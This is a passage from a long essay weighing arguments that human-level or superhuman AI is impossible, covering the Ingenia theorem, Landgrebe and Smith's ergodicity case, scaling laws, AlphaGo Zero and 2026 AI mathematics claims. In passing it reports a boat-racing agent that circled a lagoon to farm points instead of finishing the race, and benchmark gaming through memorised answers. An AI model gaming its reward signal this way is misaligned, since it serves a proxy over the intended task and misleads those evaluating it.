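Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each one pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors and no bias. She may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than K that behaves at least slightly like a person. With probability at least δ(n), the program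 A that she finds must satisfy:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n), for situations s drawn from D

- D is the distribution of human behaviour, meaning how often each pairing of a situation with a behaviour occurs.
- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits, so n measures how complex situations can be.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s.
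- |B_s| / |B| is the share of behaviours that are human-like in s, which is also how often a random choice would be right.
- A(s) is what the program does in situation s.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the program has to beat a random choice.
- δ(n) is the chance that Dr. Ingenia's method produces such a program at all.
- K is the space she has for storing the program.

Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be small, as long as they shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if there are eight possible behaviours and two are human-like, a random choice is right 25% of the time. With n = 10 and ε(n) = 1/n², ε(n) is 1%, so the program only has to be right 26% of the time. This standard is deliberately very low. If meeting even this standard is infeasible, building a convincing artificial person must be infeasible too.

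### The Ingenia theorem

The proof relies on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs, each made up of a string x of n bits and a single bit y. One of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some fast program no longer than k predicts y from x every time, or no program of that length does appreciably better than a coin flip. The solver has to say which is true. In the second case, the success rate is at most 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With n = 100 and c = ½, this is about 50.1%.

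Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable, even though a perfect program and a useless one could hardly be more different. The solver has only the data, not the program, and there are far too many possible programs to try them all.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could apply it to the puzzle, treating each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour. The method might succeed only occasionally, so she would run it many times. If it worked 1% of the time, 500 runs would have a 99% chance of including a success. She would test every resulting program on fresh pairs and keep the best one. If that program clearly beat a coin flip, a perfect program must exist, and otherwise none does. Each of these steps is fast, so she would have a fast solution to an intractable puzzle. They conclude that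 no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist, a result they call the Ingenia theorem.

They conclude from the theorem that anything engineers build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and that present systems are decoys that look human only because people don't test them hard enough. They also argue that building one ability at a time wouldn't help. If engineers could quickly build and join separate models of language, reasoning and perception, they would have a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

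One of these conclusions doesn't follow even if the theorem holds. Van Rooij and colleagues write that AI systems will always be "wrong in exponentially many situations", but a program can be wrong in that many situations and still fail so rarely that a person might never notice. With n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ situations, so a program that failed in one out of a million would be wrong in about 10²⁴ of them.

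The theorem also concerns whether a machine acts like a person, not how capable it is. The best chess programs often play moves that no human would consider. Such a move counts as a failure in the formula because it lies outside B_s, but it doesn't count against premise 2.

### Any data, or human data?

Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that van Rooij and colleagues give D two meanings. When they describe Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it is any distribution from which a computer can quickly produce samples. Her method might work well on human behaviour but fail on the data in the puzzle. In that case it wouldn't solve the puzzle, and there would be no contradiction.

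The proof does work if AI-by-Learning means learning from every distribution of this kind. But then it shows only that any fast learning method will fail on some data, which computer scientists have known in outline since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. It doesn't show that human behaviour is such data.

Guerzhoy supports this by showing that the same reasoning leads to false conclusions. The proof doesn't depend on the data coming from people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The same steps would then imply that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. They would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which almost any learning method can do. The proof must therefore contain a mistake, or its formal problem must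 differ from the one described in words.

He compares the mistake to one that people make about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of yes-or-no conditions can all be true at once. The problem is NP-hard in general, but it's easy when every condition involves only two unknowns, so a particular list isn't necessarily hard just because it is a satisfiability problem.

Van Rooij and colleagues might say that their version of the task is easier than the real one, since no engineer has perfect data. Guerzhoy answers that it is easier in some respects but harder in another, because it requires success on arbitrary data. So their result isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

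His objection seems to me decisive against the proof as it stands — and it is hard to see a simple repair.

Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, although one could be drawn from their paper. They note that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Human behaviour would then include the results of arbitrary programs, some of which no fast method can learn. Guerzhoy doubts that this kind of defence works, because people who do long computations usually write down the steps, and learning is easier if the data include those steps. People also tend to follow procedures that are already published, often as computer code.

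This defence has a further problem. Suppose a woman enciphers her diary with a secret key. A machine that sees only the diary and the cipher text might never learn to predict what she will write next, but neither would her neighbours. Premise 2 is that machines can learn what humans can learn, so it doesn't require a machine to break codes that no human can break.

### Guessing the next bit

Any repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems, which generalise the earlier example of the four boxes, show that every learning method does only as well as guessing on average across all possible problems.

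A learner might see the first two bits of an eight-bit string and then have to guess each of the other six, finding out after each guess whether it was right. Of the 256 possible strings, only four repeat a block of one or two bits throughout: 00000000, 11111111, 01010101 and 10101010.

| Rule for guessing | Correct over all 256 strings | Correct over the four repeating strings |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the bit from two places back | 50% | 100% |
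| Choose the opposite of that bit | 50% | 0% |
| Always guess 0 | 50% | 50% |

The sensible rule is no better than the perverse one if every string is equally likely, but it is perfect if the world produces only repeating strings. Its success therefore depends on whether its bias suits the world.

The Ingenia theorem concerns a more troublesome kind of string. Suppose a short program turns a secret key of 100 bits into a long string that looks random. The program and the key determine the whole string, so it isn't arbitrary. But a learner who lacks the key might have to try up to 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, which is the 40,000-year calculation again. So data is learnable only if it has a pattern that the learner's bias helps to find.

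Much of human behaviour has patterns that learners can find. Chess players follow the rules, speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language, and photographs contain edges and surfaces at every scale. Guerzhoy notes that the network that succeeded on ImageNet used convolution, a strong bias suited to natural images. He admits that nobody may ever find a bias equally well suited to general intelligence, but no one has proved that finding one is impossible.

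In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) also argues from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that speak. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either the standard assumption about NP-hard problems is wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is less convincing than his earlier criticism. Dr. Ingenia has to learn from samples of human behaviour, and evolution didn't. Intractability also describes how work grows over a whole family of problems, so we can't conclude much from one planet's history.

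A child sees and hears a limited sample of human behaviour and becomes thoroughly human-like within about twenty years, so at least one kind of learner can do what Dr. Ingenia is trying to do. Evolution gave children a bias that helps them learn, and engineers would have to find one about as good. They may fail, but the Ingenia theorem gives no reason to think they must.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls success inevitable must prove that a tractable method exists and that they have it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. The lack of proof is a good answer to anyone who thinks human-level AI is certain, but it has less force against someone who thinks it very probable, because people often have good evidence, but no proof, that a method will work. In 2012, for example, nobody had proved that training would find good weights for ImageNet.

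### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, don't rely on how long learning takes. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, however fast computers become. In brief, their argument runs:

1. The only way to engineer a machine as intelligent as a person is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
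2. Such software requires a mathematical model that can predict how the system behaves.
3. Nobody can build a model of this kind for a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

They call a system complex when its parts can change what they do, the parts' effects depend on the context, and energy constantly flows in and out. Living things and the weather are examples. A clock is complicated but not complex in this sense, because its parts always keep the same functions and obey the same equations.

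Landgrebe and Smith infer that the singularity is impossible as well. They think a machine would at first need people's help to build a better machine, and that only an AGI could persuade people to help. They compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine, and say that AGI would require a mathematical discovery more far-reaching than calculus. They don't expect machines to match even a crow's general abilities.

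William Rapaport, who also replied to Arel, objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) that this shows only what is impossible in practice with today's mathematics and doesn't exclude other kinds of theory. He also doubts that a machine would need a perfect model of the brain, and suggests that one might even be unhelpful.

The last point counts against the first step of the argument. Nobody has a mathematical model of a grandmaster's brain, yet chess programs beat grandmasters. Landgrebe and Smith accept successes like this, but attribute them to the fixed rules and narrow scope of games. That may explain why the programs succeed, but they still do so without emulating a human player. Landgrebe and Smith would need a separate reason to think that emulation becomes necessary outside games.

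Language models still make odd mistakes, but they now hold long and useful conversations on almost any subject, and nobody had to emulate a nervous system to build them. Conversation was supposed to be something machines could not learn, because talk has no fixed rules and its context keeps changing. The 2022 book has a section titled "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". It was published in August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

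### A bet that grows on average and ruins most players

Landgrebe and Smith restated their case in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026). They now rely mainly on the idea that minds and their surroundings are non-ergodic.

A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories at a single moment. In symbols:

lim (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X], as T grows without limit

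Here X(t) is the quantity at time t, T is how long someone observes it, and E[X] is its average over all possible histories. Rolling one fair die 6,000 times gives an average close to 3.5, and so does rolling 6,000 dice once. An ergodic system also has no separate regions in which a history could get stuck. Simon (2023) explains in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* that averaging over the possible states of a non-ergodic system won't predict the path it actually takes.

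Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly bets all their wealth on a coin toss, which multiplies it by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average of the two factors is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who gets one head and one tail ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original amount, a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

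Suppose that many players each start with £100. After two rounds, a quarter of them have £225, half have £90 and a quarter have £36. The average is £110.25, although three players in four have lost money. After a hundred rounds, a few enormous fortunes have raised the average to about £13,000, but a player with fifty heads and fifty tails has 52 pence, and only about 14% of players are ahead.

Machine learning uses a system's average error on its training examples to estimate its error on future ones. The estimate is reliable if past and future examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future never comes from the same distribution as the past. By their argument, excellent performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance later.

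Landgrebe and Smith's example doesn't support this. The bet is non-ergodic, but anyone can model it in a line of code, and a learner that watched a few hundred rounds would discover both factors and the odds. They concede that the example is too simple to represent real complex systems, but then being non-ergodic can't be what makes those systems impossible to learn.

If a country randomly assigned every worker a permanent wage of £20 or £40 an hour, the average would be £30, but nobody would ever earn that, so the process would be non-ergodic. Yet each worker could predict next year's wage perfectly from this year's. Prediction gets difficult when the rules change over time, which statisticians call non-stationarity. Landgrebe and Smith probably mean this, since they also say that complex systems have no stable set of possible states. But non-stationarity comes in degrees, and learning is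 still useful when the world changes slowly.

The lack of a guarantee also doesn't make success impossible. A doctor who trained in 1990 had no guarantee that the training would still be useful in 2020, but most of it was.

### Networks, brains and stable functions

Defenders of AI have two theoretical answers, and Landgrebe and Smith reject both. The first is the universal approximation theorem, which states that a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy, provided the inputs stay within fixed bounds and the layer is large enough. Roughly, each unit can act as a switch that comes on at a certain input. Adding the outputs of many switches gives a staircase, and a staircase with steps 0.01 high can follow a smoothly rising curve to within 0.01. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what someone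 perceives to what they do, some network can reproduce it.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that real-world inputs don't stay within fixed bounds, that intelligent behaviour may not be a stable function, and that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network. The last point is correct and important. Guerzhoy likewise concludes that, given the theorem, the question is no longer what networks can represent but what they can learn.

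The third reply is weaker. A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday, but the function can take the whole history as its input, not just the latest question. Legg and Hutter's agent with two levers worked like this.

The second answer is that a computer can simulate any physical system, including a brain. The physicist David Deutsch proposed the general principle in 1985, with a quantum computer as the simulator. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system's initial state and a mathematical description of its energy determine how it changes. Given both for a brain, the computer could calculate everything the brain does next.

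Landgrebe and Smith have three objections. The principle is an unproven conjecture. Nobody could measure the state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain, or of the surroundings with which it constantly exchanges energy. And a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain, which would not help predict an open environment.

The second objection rules out copying a brain particle by particle, but not Chalmers's more modest proposal of copying it in just enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Neuroscientists don't yet know whether that would require copying every molecule or only the neurons and their connections.

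The third objection sets too high a standard. A simulated brain that received signals from the world would only have to respond to them as the original brain would. It wouldn't have to predict the world, which the original can't do either.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they agree that intelligence comes from a physical system. They define it partly as the ability to respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". This makes their position hard to maintain, because if a physical brain can cope with such processes without a complete model of them, then coping doesn't require one. They would have to show that a brain has some means of coping that no program could have, and they don't identify one in their argument from ergodicity.

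### Learning after the world has changed

People also have more preparation than that definition implies. An adult has decades of experience, all from a past as non-ergodic as a machine's training data. People do badly too when the world changes abruptly. Few economists foresaw the 2008 financial crisis, though they had spent their careers studying the system that failed.

Still, people recover from such surprises because they go on learning, and a machine can do the same. Suppose a shop sells 100 newspapers a day until a rival opens, after which it sells 60. A forecast fixed at 100 is then wrong by 40 every day. A forecast that moves halfway towards each day's actual sales is wrong by 40 on the first day, then by 20, 10 and 5. This rule uses no information about the rival, but its forecast is nearly right within a week. If sales varied wildly from day to day, both the rule and the shopkeeper's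 experience would be useless.

The argument from ergodicity is therefore most effective against a system that stops learning when training ends and keeps no record of later events. Language models without a memory come close to this. With a memory, they can adapt to games they have never seen, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, although the rules of those games stay the same. It is uncertain how well machines can adapt over years in a world whose rules change. That depends on how quickly they learn compared with how quickly the world changes, which experiments would have to measure.

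### Flawed tests and unsolved problems

Landgrebe and Smith know that many people will cite test scores instead of theory, so they also argue that the scores are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model succeeds if its fix for a reported fault passes the project's own tests. The best models reached about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked.

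In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on the subset. According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that those solutions were in their training data.

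Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct work lower it. So the audit is a good reason to distrust the 80%, but not to assume that the true figure is much lower. Leading models initially scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a later test that draws partly on private code. But its designers chose longer and harder problems, and Landgrebe and Smith admit that this explains some of the drop.

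When a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. This is known as Goodhart's law, and it has affected tests of AI models. Some commercial models could guess the wording of wrong answers that researchers had removed from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to do without having seen the originals. Models that grade other models tend to prefer longer answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, and published only the best result.

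This is a fair account of why a high score on a public test proves little. But it can't explain how AI systems have solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, because they had no solution to memorise. Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on text that is absent from their training material, and a new proof is an example of such text. They could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike a business or a friendship. They would then keep the claim about open-ended surroundings but concede a large part of intellectual work to machines, including much of what AI researchers do.

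Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad tests don't prove their thesis. SWE-bench's failure to show that a model can program isn't evidence that it can't. They propose a better test, using material that examiners keep renewing and developers can't see in advance, and predict that machines will fail it. But they also say they are confident that nobody can design a test that stays reliable and that developers won't learn to exploit. If so, a machine that passed their test would not persuade them, and it's unclear what evidence would.

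A more useful test would give a machine a months-long job working with people who change their minds, and compare its work with that of a competent person who started on the same day. Success would be direct evidence that a machine can learn in the kind of world Landgrebe and Smith describe. Repeated failure by systems that had memory and could keep learning would be better evidence for their view than the mathematics of ergodicity.

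## Can machine learning go beyond the human level?

Premise 3 is that machine learning can produce systems more capable than the best people. Alternatively, machines might learn everything people can and then stop improving because they have nothing left to learn from.

### Extendible methods

Chalmers offers a general argument for expecting this. He calls a way of making intelligence an extendible method if people can easily improve it and so get more intelligent systems. His argument goes from human-level AI to AI+, a machine more intelligent than any person:

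1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces it, people will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, if there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI+.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition, since a method counts as extendible only if someone can improve it and the improvement produces greater intelligence. The argument therefore depends on step 1, which could be false because some ways of making intelligence don't obviously extend.

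Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence every day, but parents who got better at reproducing wouldn't have cleverer children. Genetic engineering might change that. Similarly, more accurate copying can improve a crude brain emulation, but a perfect copy of an average brain has only average intelligence. Chalmers thinks emulation could still help indirectly, for example if people ran many copies on fast hardware and had them work on another way to create greater intelligence.

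Chalmers thinks that if machine learning produces human-level AI, people will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, objects that progress in learning algorithms has been neither rapid nor easy, and that an algorithm often reaches a level of performance on a task that no amount of adjustment will improve. But he also says that the big advances in speech recognition and vision came largely from more data and deeper networks. Those advances extended the learning process without requiring a much better algorithm, which is enough for Chalmers's argument.

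Chalmers also considers the objection that people are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that our ability to build intelligence stops exactly at our own level. He finds this implausible, and it would be a strange coincidence. The human brain has to run on about 20 watts and be small enough at birth to fit through the birth canal, while a data centre has neither limit.

Machine learning could stop near the human level for a reason other than coincidence, though, because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. If that makes them copies of people, they may resemble brain emulation more than Chalmers supposed.

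### More computation, smaller gains

The simplest way to extend a language model's training is to use a larger network, more text and more compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much this helps in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a model that is always certain and right has a loss of 0. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with compute well spent, loss fell along a smooth curve:

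L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

- L is the loss.
- C is the compute used in training.
- C₀ is a constant that they estimated from their experiments.

Ten times the compute reduces the loss, or prediction error, by about 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Another 11% reduction requires ten times as much compute again. Halving the loss would require 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. The returns diminish steeply, although the improvement was remarkably regular.

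Kaplan's group had advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger network. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found instead that the network and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion adjustable numbers, beat a model with 280 billion that had used about the same compute, because Chinchilla had trained on more than four times as much text.

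They also separated the loss into two parts. Human text is partly unpredictable, so some loss will remain however good the model is, and they estimated this part at 1.69. The rest is reducible, and in their formula ten times the compute removes about 30% of it. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible, so ten times the compute would bring it down to about 1.86. The research institute Epoch AI re-analysed the data in 2024 and got somewhat different constants but a curve of the same general shape.

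A small fall in loss, such as from 1.94 to 1.86, can make the difference between failing at a task and doing it. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. A model that learns to multiply will predict a few digits much better and everything else no better, so its average loss hardly changes. Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a hundred steps without error 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes them 90% of the time.

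Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden new abilities result from all-or-nothing scoring like this, and that the underlying skill improves gradually. They may well be right, but much useful work is also all-or-nothing. For example, a proof is invalid if even one step in a hundred is wrong.

However, none of this takes a model beyond the human level. The scaling laws describe how well a model predicts human text, and the best it can do by that measure is to predict the text perfectly.

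### Better than the teachers?

Learning by imitation means learning from examples that pair a situation with what a person did in it. Sutton told Patel that the implicit suggestion is that the learner should do what the person did. This seems to imply that an imitator can't be better than its teachers.

A system that learns by imitation can sometimes outperform its teachers. It can learn from many of them, and nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of the text a language model learns from. It can also cancel out their mistakes. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of weak players find the right move, while the other 60% split evenly among six different blunders. A model that always plays the most common move will be right every time, even though most of the players are wrong. Edwin Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Transcendence* (2024) by training a network only on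 games by players rated 1,000 or below. The network played at a level of about 1,500.

The best human players are rated above 2,800, so this superiority is modest. It also fails when most of the teachers make the same mistake, because the most common move is then a bad one.

Learning from outcomes has no such limit. The learner tries something, finds out how well it worked and adjusts, whether or not any person has ever tried the same thing. But a beginner who tries things at random rarely succeeds at anything hard. Patel raised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic, which involves so many steps, from preparing bait to making the meat safe, that nobody could work them all out alone. A young hunter has to copy the elders first and make small changes later. Sutton accepted the account but called such copying a small addition to trial and error.

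### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The board game Go provides an unusually clear comparison of the two kinds of learning. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned by imitation. Its network trained on some 30 million positions from strong human players' games until it could predict their next move 57% of the time. It then improved by playing against versions of itself. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its 37th move in the second game, and several commentators took the move for a mistake.

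The following year, David Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. This program saw no human games. It knew the rules and started by playing at random. Its network looks at a position and produces a probability p(a) for each possible move a, along with a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program searches through many continuations and arrives at revised probabilities π(a), which are usually better because they take account of what would happen next. When the game ends, the result z is +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to make the following quantity smaller (apart from a minor term that discourages large weights):

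(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a), summed over all moves a

If the program forecast 0.2 and went on to win, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A forecast of 0.9 would have given only 0.01, so training pushes the forecasts towards the actual results. The second part is smallest when p equals π, so it trains the network to choose, without searching, the moves that it previously needed a search to find. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds even better moves. In a sense AlphaGo Zero does imitate, but it imitates a slightly stronger version of itself, which improves as the network does.

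After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Silver's team also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professional players' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it at Go within a day of starting to learn.

AlphaZero then used almost the same method to learn chess and shogi as well as Go. After nine hours of training on chess, it played a thousand games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155 and losing 6. In those nine hours of training, it played 44 million games on thousands of specialised chips. A person playing one game a minute without stopping would need more than eighty years to play that many.

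Even a superhuman program can have weaknesses that few people share. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues found a way to beat KataGo, a Go program that uses AlphaZero's approach, in more than 97% of games. The method is to surround one of KataGo's groups of stones, a threat the program fails to detect. A good amateur can learn the method and would probably recognize it if an opponent tried it. KataGo beats professionals at ordinary Go, but training against copies of itself had left it with this weakness.

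### The signal of success

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by Silver and Sutton, generalises from such programs. It argues that AI has nearly used up the good human data, and that systems will come to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. One example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, with a computer checking each one.

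They also explain why imitation could hold a machine back. A system that learned to reason from human writings of 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world through spirits, and one trained on writings from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To overturn such a theory, somebody has to make predictions and see them fail.

Silver and Sutton distrust rewards that come from a person's opinion of an answer, because they think ratings given before anyone tries the result limit what a system can achieve. A rater who only reads a cake recipe can't reward an idea they fail to appreciate, whereas someone who eats the cake can say whether it tastes good. The claim is probably too strong, since people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced, though only up to a point.

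So the method requires a signal of success that is easy to obtain, because the learner may need it millions of times, and reliable, because the learner will exploit any fault in it. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

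Fields differ enormously in the signals they can offer:

| Field | Sign of success | Typical wait | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Winning the game | Seconds, in self-play | None |
| Formal mathematics | A computer accepts the proof | Seconds to hours | The formal statement may not be the intended one |
| Programming | The tests pass | Minutes | Tests miss some faults |
| Cancer treatment | Survival after five years | Five years | Patients differ in many other ways |
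| Economic policy | Growth and employment | Years | Economists dispute what caused them |
| Moral philosophy | None that everyone accepts | None | Philosophers dispute the standard itself |

Thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait for evidence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, points out that if an agent speeds up while its environment doesn't, the agent has more time to reflect but less information for each thought. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than an oncologist still has to wait five years for five-year survival rates. It could use a quicker measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks, but tumours sometimes shrink without the patient living any longer.

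After their model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, researchers at OpenAI acknowledged to Scientific American that the tasks that matter for AGI "won't be easy to judge as correct or not". We should therefore expect success in mathematics if machines go past people wherever the training signal is good, but we can infer much less from it about medicine or politics.

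### Mathematics in 2026

Claims that machine learning has gone beyond the human level deserve some suspicion. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list hadn't known about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

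Tests with fixed answers avoid that confusion. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The correction addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to many of them, although Epoch kept some back. Because the people who wrote the test already knew the answers, even a perfect score can't show that a machine has gone beyond all humans.

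Open problems can show whether machine learning goes beyond the human level. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 of them, and AI solved 2, or about 3%, in a run with a fixed budget. That rate is a useful corrective to announcements that mention only successes, though most mathematicians never solve as many as 2.

A better-known success concerns unit distances. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square with unit sides give four such pairs, while four points forming two unit equilateral triangles with a shared side give five. For large n, mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this with an infinite family of better arrangements. OpenAI had not trained this general-purpose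 model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports experts' reservations. The argument used familiar tools, though apparently in a new way, and people had to tidy it up before it was fully convincing. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture. That makes the achievement look less superhuman in one way, since experts might have managed it had they looked for a counterexample. But a system that only imitated experts would repeat a mistaken belief they shared.

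Later in the year, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results by Astra. OpenAI said that Astra produced the mathematical arguments itself, and that OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Experts who read the paper closely told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent human ideas without properly citing them.

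### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and selected the results it judged significant. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science.

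Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this isn't really a success rate, because OpenAI chose what to publish and a family may contain several results. OpenAI also withheld the prompts and, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) notes, the problems the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to release those problems too. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which kinds of problem are hard for the model.

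The results have been only partly checked, and about 42% of the main ones came with a Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one argument and two papers that relied on it. OpenAI revised 14 other papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

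The papers are hard to read, even for specialists. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) described a senior colleague who couldn't make sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems. An obscure proof is still a discovery if it is correct, but its obscurity slows down checking. Most of the results have no Lean proof, so human checking is the only way to establish that they are correct.

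Lean can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but not that it proves what the accompanying paper describes. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean code didn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

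Bigger claims followed in November, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) says that Anthropic's version has passed three independently written proof checkers, though no one has documented a full review by mathematicians. Passing the three checkers is strong evidence that the formal proof is valid.

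The result in another November paper, from OpenAI, is less certain. The paper claims that the amount of arithmetic needed to multiply two n × n grids of numbers grows as n^2.25 and that no method can do better. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims to have reduced the exponent to 2, and the two claims can't both be right. The OpenAI paper may still contain a result its publishers didn't know about. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two computer scientists who read the paper noticed that one intermediate step, if correct, answers a separate question open since the early 1970s.

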